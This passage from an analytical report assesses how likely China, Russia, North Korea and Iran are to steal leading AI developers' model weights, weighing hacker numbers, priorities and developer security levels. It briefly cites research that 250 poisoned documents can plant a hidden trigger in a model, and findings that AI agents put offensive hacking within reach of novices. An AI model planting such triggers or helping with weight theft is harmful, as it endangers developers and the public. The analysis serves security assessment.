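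These polls show that many people close to the subject expect a theft, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. The groups were tiny, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than other security experts do. Also, the 78 percent is the share of people who agreed with a statement, not the probability they gave to a theft.

Dean's forecast of the developers' security has held up fairly well. The reviews that the Financial Times described put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, roughly where he expected the leader to be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), members of the AI 2027 team judged in August that neither company deserved level 3, because neither was secure against current AI agents. They added that the companies' protection of model weights alone might be better.

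The same update put AI progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, up from the roughly 65 percent that AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) had calculated in February. If the theft were delayed in proportion, counting from April 2025, it would fall between spring and the end of 2027. But it could happen sooner, because spies don't have to wait for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from April 2026, noted that a model had found thousands of zero-days about a year earlier than the scenario predicted.

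The forecast has been less accurate about Chinese politics. In the scenario, China begins to merge its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but the August update found no sign of this. A Chinese government that hasn't made AI its top project is less likely to give a theft one of its few top-priority slots, although it could still approve an ordinary operation. The State of AI Report (2026) makes nine forecasts for the coming year, including that an AI-led attack will steal a closed leading model's complete weights.

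### The case that hard operations stay rare

RAND and Smeets give good reasons to think that experts are scarce and that the most demanding operations are therefore rare. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of expert staff is the main reason cyberattacks have not had broad, lasting effects. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage significantly.

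Sulmeyer writes about attacks that change the course of a conflict, and only some of their difficulties apply to theft. An attacker who wants to disable a country's power supply has to predict what will happen when the systems fail, which a thief doesn't need to do. For AI developers, the most important part of Sulmeyer's argument is about expert staff.

The same caution applies to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank report that attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Ukraine partly to the labor they require. According to the report, sophisticated attacks need months of planning and thousands of hours of work. That is a serious obstacle for a general who needs results within days. But 5,000 hours is only about two and a half weeks' work for 50 people, far less than the 100 person-years of a standard state operation. If thousands of hours were enough to steal a model, any of the four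 countries could supply that labor.

Political caution limits theft less than it limits sabotage. China's leaders would worry about war if their hackers shut down American ports, but past exposure of Chinese espionage has done little lasting harm to the people in charge. Lohn says he now hears less hope that ideology will restrain China from hacking for commercial gain. Caution may still hold back a very large operation, because its discovery could harm China more than the discovery of an ordinary theft would.

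The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Officials who warn of Chinese theft are mostly describing operations that China can run in large numbers, while RAND and Smeets explain why the most difficult operations are rare. The leading developers are at about level 3, so the officials' view is the better guide to the present. If the developers reach level 4, the shortage of experts will matter much more.

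### China

With AI developers' security at its current level, limited capacity does not cap Chinese attacks on them. The MSS has many teams that already steal technology, and any of them could drop a minor target to attack an AI developer instead.

How much China wants American models therefore matters more than how many hackers it has. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work (Chan 2026). Lohn similarly thinks that American companies want the most capable models at any cost, while China wants cheap, freely available ones that the whole world will use.

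China also has reasons to distrust a stolen American model. It blocks American AI services at home, and its government worries about the views a model's designers may have built into it. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. An intelligence service would have to check for such triggers before it relied on a stolen model for anything important.

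Others think China's weaknesses push it toward theft. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the same House committee that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to meet its ambitions and must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. He may well be right about Chinese companies, but they can meet much of their demand by distilling American models, often through what the NSA, CISA and the FBI call a gray market of proxies.

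The developers' own security research gives the MSS a stronger motive to attack them. Lohn points out that companies such as Anthropic hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. A thief who copied one developer's backlog might get as many flaws in a day as security companies give the MSS's database in a year, though some would be useless and others would soon be fixed. The stolen flaws could give the MSS new ways into its other targets, which would partly offset the effort spent on the theft.

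If the developers reach level 4, China's limited capacity will start to protect them. To attack them, the MSS or the military would have to give up one of a handful of top-priority operations. Xi Jinping might have to choose between stealing an American model and getting access he wants for a war over Taiwan, and he could still choose the model.

### Russia

Russia's limits are harder to judge because nobody has a credible count of its hackers. Its services don't share their people, so the relevant portfolio is a single service's. If the SVR had ten equally valuable targets with 30 teams each, a developer that doubled in value would gain 12.5 teams and each of the other nine targets would lose 1.4. That is a larger loss for each of the other targets than in a program with 50 targets, but it wouldn't prevent the attack.

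The SVR could very probably carry out an ordinary operation against an AI developer. Arnold also names Russia's intelligence services as capable of stealing AI secrets. A top-priority operation is much less likely while the war in Ukraine continues, because Moscow needs the same patient, skilled people to learn what Ukraine and NATO are planning. Russia has also lost many of the engineers who could best use stolen training methods. For now, the war probably does more to protect AI developers from Russia's best hackers than the size of Russia's hacking program does.

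### North Korea

A top-priority operation would take 30 to 59 percent of North Korea's hackers, strictly defined, and would require skills that most of them probably don't have. North Korea therefore effectively lacks the capacity for an attack of that size.

North Korean hackers assigned to a standard operation against an AI developer could be stealing cryptocurrency instead. A hundred average hackers stole $61 million to $119 million in 2025, so the attack would have to be expected to yield more than that, unless Kim Jong-un could spare a less successful team.

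A stolen model might repay the cost of the attack by helping the hackers steal more. If a hundred people are 3 to 6 percent of the hackers, the model would have to raise everyone's takings by the same 3 to 6 percent for the regime to break even within a year, or by 6 to 12 percent if the attack had only an even chance of success. Gains of that size aren't implausible for a model with exceptional hacking skills, but they have to come on top of what free Chinese models already offer, and they would shrink as those models improved. North Korea will probably attack AI developers occasionally, and more often if a restricted model becomes much better at robbing exchanges than the models North Korea can download.

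### Iran

Iran probably has enough people for a standard operation, but it is doubtful that enough of them have the right skills. If its thousands of recruits number 2,000 to 9,000, a hundred-person operation would take 1 to 5 percent of them. Experts disagree about how skilled the recruits are.

Skilled Iranian hackers also have more urgent work, and a stolen American model would do little to help the regime survive the next few months. Limited capacity therefore probably reduces Iranian attacks on the leading AI developers, much more than it reduces Chinese ones.

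AI agents may weaken the protection that limited capacity gives AI developers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Iran has plenty of such people, and they might be able to break into a small supplier or a poorly protected startup well before they could steal the weights of a leading model.
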